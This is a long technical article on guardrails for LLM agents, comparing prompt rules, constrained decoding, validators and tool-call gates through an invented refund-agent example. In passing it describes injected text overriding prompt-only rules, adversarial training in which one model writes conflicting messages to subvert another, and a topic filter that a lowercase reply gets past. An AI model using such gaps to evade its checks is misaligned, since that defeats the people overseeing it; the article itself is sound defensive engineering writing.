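# Guardrails and runtime assertions for LLM agents: checking format, evidence and behaviour

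## How an agent runs, and the three kinds of constraint placed on it

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM calls tools in a loop until it delivers a result. The tools are ordinary functions that, for example, look up a database record, run a command or send a payment. The model's choices vary from run to run, and text in a web page or a customer's message can influence them, so developers put checks and limits, called guardrails, around the model. Many guardrails are runtime assertions, which are conditions that the program tests while the agent runs. Developers disagree about where guardrails belong. Some write them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Others restrict the output as the model generates it, inspect the output afterwards, or control which actions the agent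 can take.

These checks matter because model outputs often control what an agent system does. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced 917 outputs from 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. They found that 48% of the outputs either decide which operations the program runs or run as code themselves. Of those, 73% go only to the program or to other models, so no person sees them before they take effect.

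### The agent loop

The harness is an ordinary program around the model that sends it prompts, runs its tool calls and decides when the run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most agents follow roughly the same steps, and a check can be added at each one.

1. The harness assembles the prompt from its instructions, the definitions of the tools and the user's request. A check at this point can turn a request away before the model reads it.
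2. The model generates a reply, which either proposes tool calls or gives the final output. During generation, software can restrict which tokens the model may choose.
3. If the reply proposes a tool call, the harness decides whether to run it. The model has produced only the name of a tool and some arguments, and nothing has happened yet. A check can let the call through, block it or hold it for a person's approval.
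4. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt. A check can inspect the result, or strip parts of it, before the model reads it.
5. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, and a last check can examine that reply before it leaves the system.

Bolin shows that in Codex a tool call and its result carry the same identifier, so a program can later match each result to its call. Anthropic's agent software lets developers add "hooks", functions that run before a tool call, after it, or when the agent finishes. Hooks run in the developer's application and take up no room in the prompt. When a hook rejects a call, the tool does not run and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. The model then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

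Checking only the last reply would miss actions the agent took earlier. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it changed along the way, and an agent with access to payments can send money several steps before it reports doing so. When several agents share a task, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that input checks run only for the first agent in the chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final output. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) bases its whole approach on checking at the tool call. It leaves the model's internal state out of the analysis and assumes only that the harness can intercept every tool call before it reaches an outside system.

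### Guardrails, assertions and traces

A guardrail is any mechanism that checks or limits what an agent takes in, produces or does while it runs. Examples include a filter on incoming messages and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and credentials the agent's process can reach. A runtime assertion is a narrower mechanism, a condition on the output or the trace that the harness tests during the run, with a stated response if the condition fails. The trace is the ordered record of one run's messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. Some assertions need the trace because the output alone omits too much. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives the example of two runs of an agent that answers questions about code, with identical prompts and final answers but different tool calls.

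Programmers relied on assertions long before there were agents. In 1969, C.A.R. Hoare published proof rules that used them to prove programs correct. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled his surprise on joining Microsoft Research, where developers used assertions to catch errors during overnight tests and removed the more resource-intensive ones before delivery. Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, saw a use for them in production software too, though few programmers had adopted them. Bertrand Meyer made them the basis of a method called design by contract. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, gives each routine a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which the routine must ensure in return. A failed precondition means there is a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition means there is one in the routine.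 The program can respond by retrying from a consistent state, or by giving up and reporting the failure to its caller, which Meyer calls "organized panic". In one of his examples, a program asks the user to type an integer and gives up after five bad entries.

That example is the closest to an agent, because the person at the keyboard, like a model, is a source of input that the programmer cannot debug. For a call to a model, as Weng and colleagues put it, the postcondition "never holds by construction"; it holds only where the program checks it. Violations are therefore expected at some rate, rather than treated as bugs. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025), which adapts Meyer's method to language models, treats meeting a contract as probabilistic and includes automatic attempts at repair. Unlike in ordinary software, developers have to keep the check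 after testing, because a model that meets a postcondition in 99% of runs will still break it about 100 times in 10,000 requests. Repeating the same call with the same input also becomes reasonable, since the next reply may differ. Meyer's advice against redundant checks assumes that a routine can keep its side of the contract, so the surrounding program still needs its own check when the routine is a model.

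Checks are also often inadequate. In the systems that Weng and colleagues examined, 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every constraint that their job required. LLM agents drew up the required constraints from a description of each call site's job, without seeing how the code enforced them, and human reviewers corrected the results. A more lenient list would give a higher figure, but some of the weak checks would be hard to defend under any list. The research agent STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate, requests "Yes." or "No.", and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". A lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer lets the topic through.

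### A refund agent and its three constraints

The running example is an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. It has three tools. `get_order` returns an order's record, including the price the customer paid. `get_policy` returns the shop's refund rules. `issue_refund` pays money back and is the only tool that changes anything outside the agent. At the end of a run, the agent must return an object in JSON, a plain-text format for data with named fields. The fields are `decision`, `amount`, `evidence` (the identifiers of the tool calls the decision is based on) and `reason`.

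The syntactic constraint is that the output must fit the schema, a machine-readable description of the required fields, their types and their allowed values. Here the schema requires a single JSON object with exactly those four fields. `decision` must be `approve`, `deny` or `escalate`, which means passing the case to a person. `amount` must be a number of zero or more, `evidence` must be a list of identifiers, and `reason` must be a non-empty text. A program can check all of this from the output alone.

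The semantic constraint requires the amount to fit the decision and the cited evidence. If the decision is `approve`, the amount must equal a sum of money in the result of at least one `get_order` or `get_policy` call c listed in `evidence`. That is, amount ∈ R(c), where R(c) is the set of sums in the result of c. If the decision is `deny` or `escalate`, the amount must be zero. A program needs the trace as well as the output to check this. The rule excludes `issue_refund` because that tool may just return the figure the model passed to it, in which case its result would not be independent evidence for the amount.

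This is a modest standard, because a matching number does not establish that the evidence supports the conclusion. A refund of the full price, for example, matches the order record even when the shop's policy allows only half. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. Hoare cautioned that proofs cannot protect against errors in the specification, and the same limit applies here.

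The behavioural constraint requires the agent to deliver exactly one decision within 12 steps. A step is one model reply, including any tool calls in it. The decision takes its own step, which leaves at most 11 steps for tool calls. (Anthropic counts turns the same way when a developer caps them.) A run breaks the constraint if it delivers no decision or more than one. For example, a harness might restart after a timeout and send the customer both a denial and an approval.

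Without a limit, an agent's loop ends only when the model stops asking for tools. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent repositories for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model for as long as the model asked for another web search, and each search lengthened the prompt for the next call. The main frameworks offer limits, but developers leave them out or attach them to the wrong loop. A limit also guarantees only that the run stops, not that the agent reaches a decision first. Requiring a decision is harder to enforce than forbidding an action, because a missing decision could still come at a later step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) therefore keeps an unmet obligation open while the run continues.

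### Three failing runs

In each run below, a customer asks for a refund on headphones that cost 40.00, and the shop's policy allows a full refund within 30 days. The labels c1, c2 and so on identify the tool calls.

The first run breaks only the syntactic constraint.

```
1   get_order("A17")             -> c1: paid 40.00, delivered 9 days ago
2   get_policy("headphones")     -> c2: full refund within 30 days
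3   issue_refund("A17", 40.00)   -> c3: done
4   {"decision": "approve", "amount": 40.00,
     "evidence": ["c1", "c2"], "explanation": "Within 30 days."}
```

The model wrote `explanation` where the schema has a field called `reason`, so the program that copies the reason into an email to the customer can't find it. A person reading this output would not notice the error, because the amount is right, the cited order record contains it, and the decision came at step 4.

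Now suppose that the customer's message gives the price as 45.00.

```
1   get_order("A17")             -> c1: paid 40.00, delivered 9 days ago
2   get_policy("headphones")     -> c2: full refund within 30 days
3   issue_refund("A17", 45.00)   -> c3: done
4   {"decision": "approve", "amount": 45.00,
     "evidence": ["c1", "c2"], "reason": "Within 30 days."}
```

The object fits the schema because 45.00 and 40.00 are both valid numbers, and the agent again acted promptly. Only a comparison with c1 and c2 exposes the error. Making that comparison at step 4 is also too late to stop the payment, which went out at step 3.

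In the last run the policy service is overloaded.

```
1      get_order("A17")             -> c1: paid 40.00, delivered 9 days ago
2-12   get_policy("headphones")     -> c2 to c12: busy, try again
13     get_policy("headphones")     -> c13: full refund within 30 days
14     issue_refund("A17", 40.00)   -> c14: done
15     {"decision": "approve", "amount": 40.00,
        "evidence": ["c1", "c13"], "reason": "Within 30 days."}
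```

The decision is well-formed and its amount matches the order record, but it is three steps late. A hard stop at step 12 would not have helped, because Anthropic's software ends a run that hits its cap with an error and no final response, leaving no decision whose form or amount a program could check.

### Where each constraint can go

Developers can apply each constraint at any of four points. They can state it in the prompt. They can enforce it during generation with constrained decoding, which removes every token that would make the output invalid at each step. They can check the finished output with a validator, which is code or a model that accepts or rejects it. Or they can use a gate, usually alongside a sandbox, to check each proposed tool call before it runs. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for example, allows a call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback, and it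 alerts a person when the agent runs out of retries.

These places differ in what it takes to break the constraint, and Weng and colleagues grade constraints by this difference. A "prompt-only" constraint fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. A "code-checked" constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A "capability-bound" constraint cannot fail, because the agent lacks the means to violate it. Of the constraints they found at the prompt stage, 67% were requests to the model that nothing else enforced. The table shows what each combination would look like for the refund agent.

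| Constraint | Prompt | Generation | Validator | Gate or sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic: the output fits the schema | The instructions list the four fields and show a sample object. | Constrained decoding permits only tokens that keep the object valid. | Code parses the object and sends any error back to the model. | The agent must submit its decision through a tool, and the gate refuses a malformed submission. |
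| Semantic: the amount matches a cited tool result | The instructions tell the model to copy the amount from a tool result and cite the call. | The harness rewrites the schema during the run so that `amount` can only be zero or a sum already returned by `get_order` or `get_policy`. | Code looks up the cited calls in the trace and compares the sums. | The gate blocks `issue_refund` unless its amount appears in an earlier `get_order` or `get_policy` result. |
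| Behavioural: exactly one decision within 12 steps | The instructions state the limit and tell the model to escalate if it is unsure. | At step 12 the harness withdraws the tools and permits only a decision object. | Code counts the decisions when the run ends and escalates the case if there is none. | The harness refuses tool calls after step 11 and blocks a second decision; the sandbox shuts the process down at a time limit. |

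## The case for stating the rules in the prompt

A rule in the prompt needs no integration. The developer adds a sentence to text that the harness already sends to the model, and the sentence still works if the shop switches to another model or framework. A validator or a gate requires code, which someone has to update whenever the schema or the refund policy changes.

An instruction can also express rules that no program can test. The shop may want its agent to be gentle with a customer who mentions a bereavement, or to escalate when a customer's story is inconsistent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, says that the meaning of the instruction to be "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgments. OpenAI therefore asks its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter.

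A model can follow the spirit of a rule more easily when the prompt gives the reason for it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. From that explanation, a model can work out that it should avoid emoji too. In the refund agent's case, suppose a customer paid 40.00 and has already had 15.00 back. The semantic constraint accepts only sums that appear in the order record, so it allows a refund of 40.00 and rejects the remaining 25.00. If the prompt explains that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid minus any earlier refunds, the model has grounds to escalate the case.

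Training experiments offer some indirect support. Anthropic trained models on the same examples of cheese preferences but different written explanations of the values behind them, and the models then expressed different values even on distant subjects such as art and transport. These experiments changed the models themselves, so they don't establish that a reason works as well when it appears only in a prompt.

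### The three constraints as instructions

For the refund agent, the instructions could look like this:

```
FORMAT
End the case with one JSON object and nothing else. A program copies
"reason" into the customer's email, so keep these four field names:
  decision   "approve", "deny" or "escalate"
  amount     a number; 0 unless you approve
  evidence   the identifiers of the tool calls you relied on
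  reason     one or two sentences for the customer
Example:
  {"decision": "approve", "amount": 25.00, "evidence": ["c1", "c2"],
   "reason": "You returned the lamp within 30 days."}

EVIDENCE
Customers sometimes misremember what they paid. Take every sum from a
get_order or get_policy result, and write the call's identifier beside
it in your working notes, for example "25.00 (c1)". Do this before you
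call issue_refund.

ENDING
A customer needs one clear answer. Give exactly one decision: approve,
deny or escalate. You have 12 replies, including the decision. If
anything is still missing after 11, escalate in the 12th.
```

The sample object follows Anthropic's advice that examples are among the most reliable ways to steer format. Under the evidence rule, the model must give the identifier when it uses the figure, so it has a chance to notice that a customer's 45.00 has no identifier. The ending rule works only if the model counts its own replies correctly. The text contains about a dozen separate requirements.

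### How models learn to rank instructions

Models follow rules in the prompt because developers train them to. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an early success with GPT-3. Researchers trained it first on demonstrations written by people, then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, in this case based on human ratings. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter original.

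An agent also reads text from people and systems that shouldn't control it, so developers train models to rank instructions by source. At OpenAI the order is system messages (from the model's provider), developer messages, user messages and, last, tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, starting from the top. Then

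Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is non-empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If a customer asks the refund agent to answer in French, the model should write a JSON object with a French `reason`, which satisfies both the shop and the customer. If the customer asks for plain text instead of JSON, no reply satisfies both, and the model should ignore the formatting request.

Guo and colleagues trained this behaviour by pairing high-priority instructions with short programs that grade the reply. A second model wrote lower-priority messages that conflicted with those instructions, tried them on the model in training and revised them within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training earned a reward when its reply passed the grader. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure so that the model could not score well by refusing everything. GPT-5-Mini's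 average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. However, its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and its handling of conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a model rewrites half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt. A developer can't easily get the same effect by explaining the ranking in the prompt, which helped little in tests on the IHEval benchmark, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). The shop therefore depends on its model's vendor for this protection.

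### Compliance as rules and turns accumulate

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules, such as an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs, appeared in every prompt, and the rest required or banned particular words. Code checked every rule. The table gives the share of replies that broke no rules. Each figure is based on 160 replies.

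| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Much of this fall would occur even if the model obeyed each rule just as reliably, because every added rule is another chance to fail. If failures were independent, Sonnet 5 would reach 23.8% on 40 rules by obeying each one 96.5% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same pattern, with fairly steady success on single instructions and falling success on all of them together. The added chances to fail don't explain the whole fall, though, because Sonnet 5's result at ten rules implies a higher rate of 99.4% per rule. Eliav also tried moving the rules from the system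 prompt to the user's message. This helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5, so developers have to test placement on the model they use.

Kutomanov measured how many rules a model can follow at once. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, was told to replace listed words in meaningless text, and could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Real instructions are harder. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from the prompts of working agent applications, on which the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instruction sets. The refund prompt, with about a dozen clear rules, is near the easy end of this range of difficulty.

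The refund agent's format rule has a different weakness in that it applies at the end of the work. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting instruction together with a second task, such as an arithmetic problem, and compliance with the instruction fell by 2 to 21%. It fell most for rules about the end of the reply, and compliance with an instruction to write JSON fell by 50% in Llama 3.3 70B, although Mittal had only six prompts of each type. Stating the rule prominently and ending the prompt with a one-sentence reminder brought overall compliance to between 90% and 100%. The remedy is simple, but format instructions can lower accuracy on the task itself.

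Compliance falls further in long conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns with 11 models, using constraints that real users had set. From the first turn to the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one constraint, by 38% with three given at the start and by 63% with constraints added one by one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one constraint but 40% when constraints were added one by one. Most of the models were small or open-weight, and an LLM judge did the grading, so the figures for the strongest current models may be better. The type of rule matters too. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that in long tool-using sessions, compliance with requirements held steady while compliance with prohibitions declined in three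 of four models. A run of 12 steps is short by comparison, and the harness can repeat the rules along the way.

### Do better models solve the problem?

Supporters of prompt constraints expect these numbers to improve without any work by the developer. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the company's rules for model behaviour. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, o3 in 80% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, so the gains had levelled off by March 2026. The test leaves out agentic tasks and trick prompts, and the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score. LLM judges can overestimate compliance. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which full compliance was 65.7% according to an LLM judge and 21.3% when checked with code.

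*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested agents on projects whose steps had prerequisites and could be cancelled or redone. With only the conversation, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of the projects without an error. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55%, and a fresh instruction each turn, such as "blocked" or "already done", raised it to 84%. With a gate that refused wrong actions, the figure was 98%. The versions that relied on text improved with more capable models, and when Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn, the results with fresh instructions and with the gate no longer differed significantly. This is probably the best evidence for stating the rules in the prompt, though a program outside the model determined each fresh instruction.

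### StateGate: moving rules out of the prompt

If each extra rule makes the others less reliable, a developer could shorten the prompt and let code enforce some of the rules. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, published a method for this in November 2026. It removes repetition, generalises over-specific passages, moves reference material elsewhere and turns suitable rules into runtime assertions. A rule may leave the prompt only if it passes four tests:

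- A program can decide whether the agent has met it.
- The evidence survives in a file or log.
- It applies at the boundary between two stages of the task.
- Deleting the sentence loses no other information.

Rules that involve taste or trade-offs fail the first test, so they stay in the prompt. Each remaining rule becomes one of four types of assertion, shown here with examples for the refund agent.

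| Assertion | What it tests | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| State field | A field in a file has a permitted value. | `decision` is one of the three allowed words. |
| State-machine membership | The run is in a permitted stage. | Evidence-gathering has ended before a refund starts. |
| Coverage count | Enough items exist. | The trace holds at least one order record and one policy result. |
| Capability whitelist | The agent used only permitted tools. | The log shows no tool beyond the agent's three. |

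If an assertion fails, the harness reruns the stage with a list of what is missing, and stops the run after a fixed number of retries. Huang and colleagues argue that the chance of an agent following all m written rules is the product of m probabilities, and that this product shrinks as rules are added and the context grows. For rules in code, the chance is (1 − δ)^m, where δ is the chance that a single check goes wrong. They assume that δ is zero when they claim perfect compliance.

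Huang and colleagues tested four set-ups on one security audit, in which the agent had to find a hidden login flaw. With a single long prompt, the agent examined six files and missed the flaw. A workflow with gates that relied on the agent's own reports produced 25,232 readable source files, but the agent analysed only 19 and also missed the flaw. With StateGate, the agent analysed all 178 files it produced and found the flaw. This result is encouraging for gates, but it doesn't show whether the shorter prompt alone would have preserved the agent's behaviour, because Huang and colleagues have not yet tested the shortening steps separately from the gates. They also give no figure for how much shorter the prompt became.

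### Silent failures, inside the prompt and outside it

All sides accept that an instruction only changes the probability of a violation and doesn't signal when one occurs. Anthropic advises developers to first try simply asking the model to follow a schema, because newer models match complex schemas reliably, "especially if implemented with retries". But a harness can retry only if some code has detected the mistake. Asking the model about its rules won't detect violations either, since a model can recall a rule correctly and still break it, as *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out. Agents also violate company policies that are in their prompts.

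Those who favour stating the rules in the prompt reply that external checks also miss whatever they were not written for. The validator approves 40.00 for the partly refunded order, and the gates in the security audit let through thousands of files that the agent never analysed. A check can also do harm when it judges wrongly. On a benchmark where the agent had to recognise from free text that an action was due, Zhang and colleagues found that showing the agent its record worked at least as well as either form of gate, and that enforcement made a smaller model perform worse than it did with no help. These cases are a good reason to keep instructions for anything that takes judgment, but not to rely on instructions alone for field names or step counts, which a few lines of code can check every time.

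## The case for making invalid output impossible to generate

When code finds a wrong field name after generation, the harness can't use the output. It has to send the error back to the model, pay for a second reply and have a plan in case that reply is wrong too. Supporters of constrained decoding prefer it because it removes invalid tokens during generation, so the model can't make these errors and nobody has to detect or repair them.

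OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on the company's benchmark, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%. In Weng and colleagues' grading, constrained decoding moves the format rule from "prompt-only" towards "capability-bound".

### From a schema to a mask

The software does part of the work once for each schema:

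1. It translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that produces every valid output and nothing else. For the refund agent, one rule says that `decision` is followed by one of three words in quotation marks.
2. It turns the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the output one character at a time and moves between states. Each state stands for a position in the object, such as "inside the value of `decision`, after the letters `de`".
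3. For each state, it works out which tokens would keep the output valid.

The rest happens at every step of generation:

4. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software looks up the allowed tokens for the current state.
5. The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. This is the mask.
6. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and moves the automaton forward.

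Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the allowed tokens exactly. Let V be the vocabulary, L the set of valid outputs and x the text so far. The allowed set is

A(x) = { v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some text y }.

A token therefore passes if at least one continuation still leads to a valid output. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula for the masked distribution. If P(v | x) is the model's own probability for token v, the masked probability is

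M(v | x) = P(v | x) / Z(x) if v ∈ A(x), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(x) is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the refund agent has just written `{"decision": "` and that each possible next word is a single token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `approve` | 0.50 | yes | 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 |
| `refund` | 0.20 | no | 0 |
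| `deny` | 0.15 | yes | 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20 |
| `escalate` | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.13 |
| `Approved` | 0.05 | no | 0 |

Z is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.75. Masking keeps the proportions between the allowed words but ignores meaning. `refund` and `Approved` were presumably other ways to approve, so 75% of the model's probability was on approval before masking and 67% after. The prompt should therefore still name the permitted words, so that the model puts its probability on them before masking. Anthropic's software does this automatically by adding a description of the expected format to the system prompt.

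### Nested data and tokens that cross boundaries

The refund object is simple enough for a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the software compiles the schema into a regular expression (a pattern for text), converts that into a finite automaton, and stores one mask per state. Each step then needs only a table lookup.

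This approach can fail on nested data. OpenAI gives the example of a schema for web pages in which each component may contain further components, to any depth. To close the brackets correctly, the software has to keep track of which ones are open and in what order, and a fixed number of states can't record unlimited depth. A pushdown automaton solves this with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end, called the top. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it at the matching closing bracket. After `{"children": [{"children": [`, the top entry is a square bracket, so the next character can't be `}`.

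Tokens also cause difficulty because they don't line up with the units of the grammar. A vocabulary may contain `{"` as one token, which opens an object and starts a field name. Tokens that close several things at once are harder to handle because the software has to check several levels of the stack. For example, `"}]` ends a string, an object and a list, so it's valid only if the string is in an object and the object is in a list.

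A simple implementation would run this check on the whole vocabulary at every step, which is 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3, according to Li and colleagues. *XGrammar* (Dong, 2024) reduces this work by checking many tokens in advance, because their validity depends only on the current position in the grammar. It checks the rest during generation, while the graphics processor runs the model. This made it up to 100 times faster than earlier engines.

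In August 2026, Li and colleagues removed the remaining checks. They proved that a finite automaton can recognise exactly those stacks on which a given token is valid. Their software combines these automata into one before generation starts, so it gets the complete mask at each step by reading the stack once. It computes masks up to 30 times faster than the best earlier method for JSON that follows a schema, and up to 700 times faster for programming languages. The model then generates text almost as fast as with no mask. These are the developers' own best cases, and preparing a complex grammar can take so long that they advise users to share the prepared grammars.

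Agents add a complication because their schemas keep changing. One request may offer dozens or hundreds of tools, and the name of the chosen tool determines which arguments are valid. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine for this case. It lets the model write freely until a tool-call marker appears, applies that tool's grammar to the arguments, and then returns to free text. It also reuses compiled pieces that several tools share and delays compiling others until the model reaches them. Compilation is more than six times faster than in earlier engines, with almost no added delay during generation, so speed is no longer a strong objection to constrained decoding.

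### Masking one token at a time

The mask at each step doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish with a valid output, so masked outputs don't follow the model's own distribution over valid outputs. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write that distribution as proportional to P(y) for every valid output y and zero for the rest. A developer could in principle sample from it by letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid output.

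Token-by-token masking gives something else. For a valid output y of n tokens, Nguyen and colleagues derive

M(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. No Z is greater than 1, so masking never makes a valid output less likely than it was before. But the divisor differs from one output to another, which changes their relative chances.

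In an invented example, the model first writes `approve` or `deny`, and the schema then allows only a closing quotation mark. After `approve`, however, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the disallowed token `_if_returned`.

| | `approve` | `deny` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability that the quotation mark follows | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the whole valid value | 0.06 | 0.36 |
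| Result of masking each token | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40 |
| Model's true distribution over valid values | 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86 |

Both words are valid at the first step, so masking changes nothing there. By the second step the first word is already fixed, and the mask turns a conditional approval into an unconditional one. Sampling from the true distribution would mostly produce denials, which weren't the model's most likely answer either. It is better to add a value for conditional approval to the schema.

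Lee and colleagues call exact sampling from the true distribution intractable and list several approximations that draw many candidate outputs and reweight them. Researchers disagree about whether masking lowers accuracy, but the commercial services described below all present masking as a way to guarantee the output's form, not to preserve the model's distribution.

### Structured output and strict tool calls

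OpenAI's first version, JSON mode, was released in 2023 and ensured valid JSON but not the right fields. Its replacement in August 2024 enforced the developer's schema. Model providers now offer schema enforcement in two forms. Structured output applies a schema to the model's reply, and strict tool calling applies one to the name and arguments of each tool call. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. In strict mode the model sends `2`, where it might otherwise send `"two"` or `"2"`. AWS offers both forms on its Bedrock service, for Claude and for open-weight models.

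Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for such schemas. The table draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides, both titled *Structured outputs*.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Schemas that contain themselves | supported | not supported |
| Minimum and maximum of a number | supported | not supported |
| Length of a list | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
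| Optional fields | none, but a field may be null | up to 24 per request |
| Fields that the schema doesn't name | always forbidden | always forbidden |
| Limits on size | 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting | 20 strict tools, 16 fields with alternative types and 180 seconds of compilation |

For the refund agent, OpenAI's service can enforce an `amount` of zero or more, while Anthropic's returns an error if the schema sets a minimum. A shop that uses Claude has to check for negative amounts in its own code. Many of the limits exist because complex schemas produce very large grammars. Anthropic says that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's set of states. The first request with a new schema is also slower, because the service has to compile it. Anthropic keeps the compiled schema for 24 hours after its last use.

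Output can still break a supported schema, because the mask keeps it possible for the model to complete a valid object but doesn't guarantee that the model will finish it. If a reply reaches its token limit in the middle of `reason`, the object has no closing brace. In OpenAI's JSON mode, a model that wasn't instructed to write JSON could produce whitespace until it reached the limit, because JSON allows whitespace.

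Refusals are another exception, because both companies let the model decline an unsafe request in ordinary words, whatever the schema requires. Anthropic's service returns a refusal with the same status code as a success, so the harness has to check a separate field for the reason the model stopped.

Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of listed values. If a schema permits "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" with no error. This mostly affects multi-word values, so `approve` and `deny` are at little risk. But an unexpected lowercase letter was enough to defeat the topic check in STORM.

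Anthropic advertises "No retries needed for schema violations", but advises developers to retry with a higher token limit when a reply is cut short. The guarantee removes most of the repair work, but the harness still needs a small check on how each reply ended.

### Agent-C: constraining the order of tool calls

A schema for `issue_refund` can require a number, but it can't require the agent to look up the order first. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks such rules while the model is generating a tool call.

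Its rule language has five main predicates. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. `Forall` sets a condition for every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls through `output()` and to current data, such as an order's owner, through `state()`. In this notation, a rule for the refund agent could be:

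```
before(issue_refund(order=o1, amount=a), True,
       f:get_order(order=o2),
       o1 == o2 && state(price_paid(o1)) >= a)
```

For every refund, the trace must contain an earlier `get_order` call for the same order, and the amount must not exceed the price in the shop's database. `True` means the rule covers all refunds.

Agent-C enforces its rules in five steps:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments, in a fixed grammar. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model generates it again.
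2. Agent-C fetches the data that the rules mention and adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula and passes this to Z3, a constraint solver. The solver determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy every rule.
4. If one could, the tool runs. If none could, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name, and the model generates a different call.
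5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message for the model's next turn, and no tool runs.

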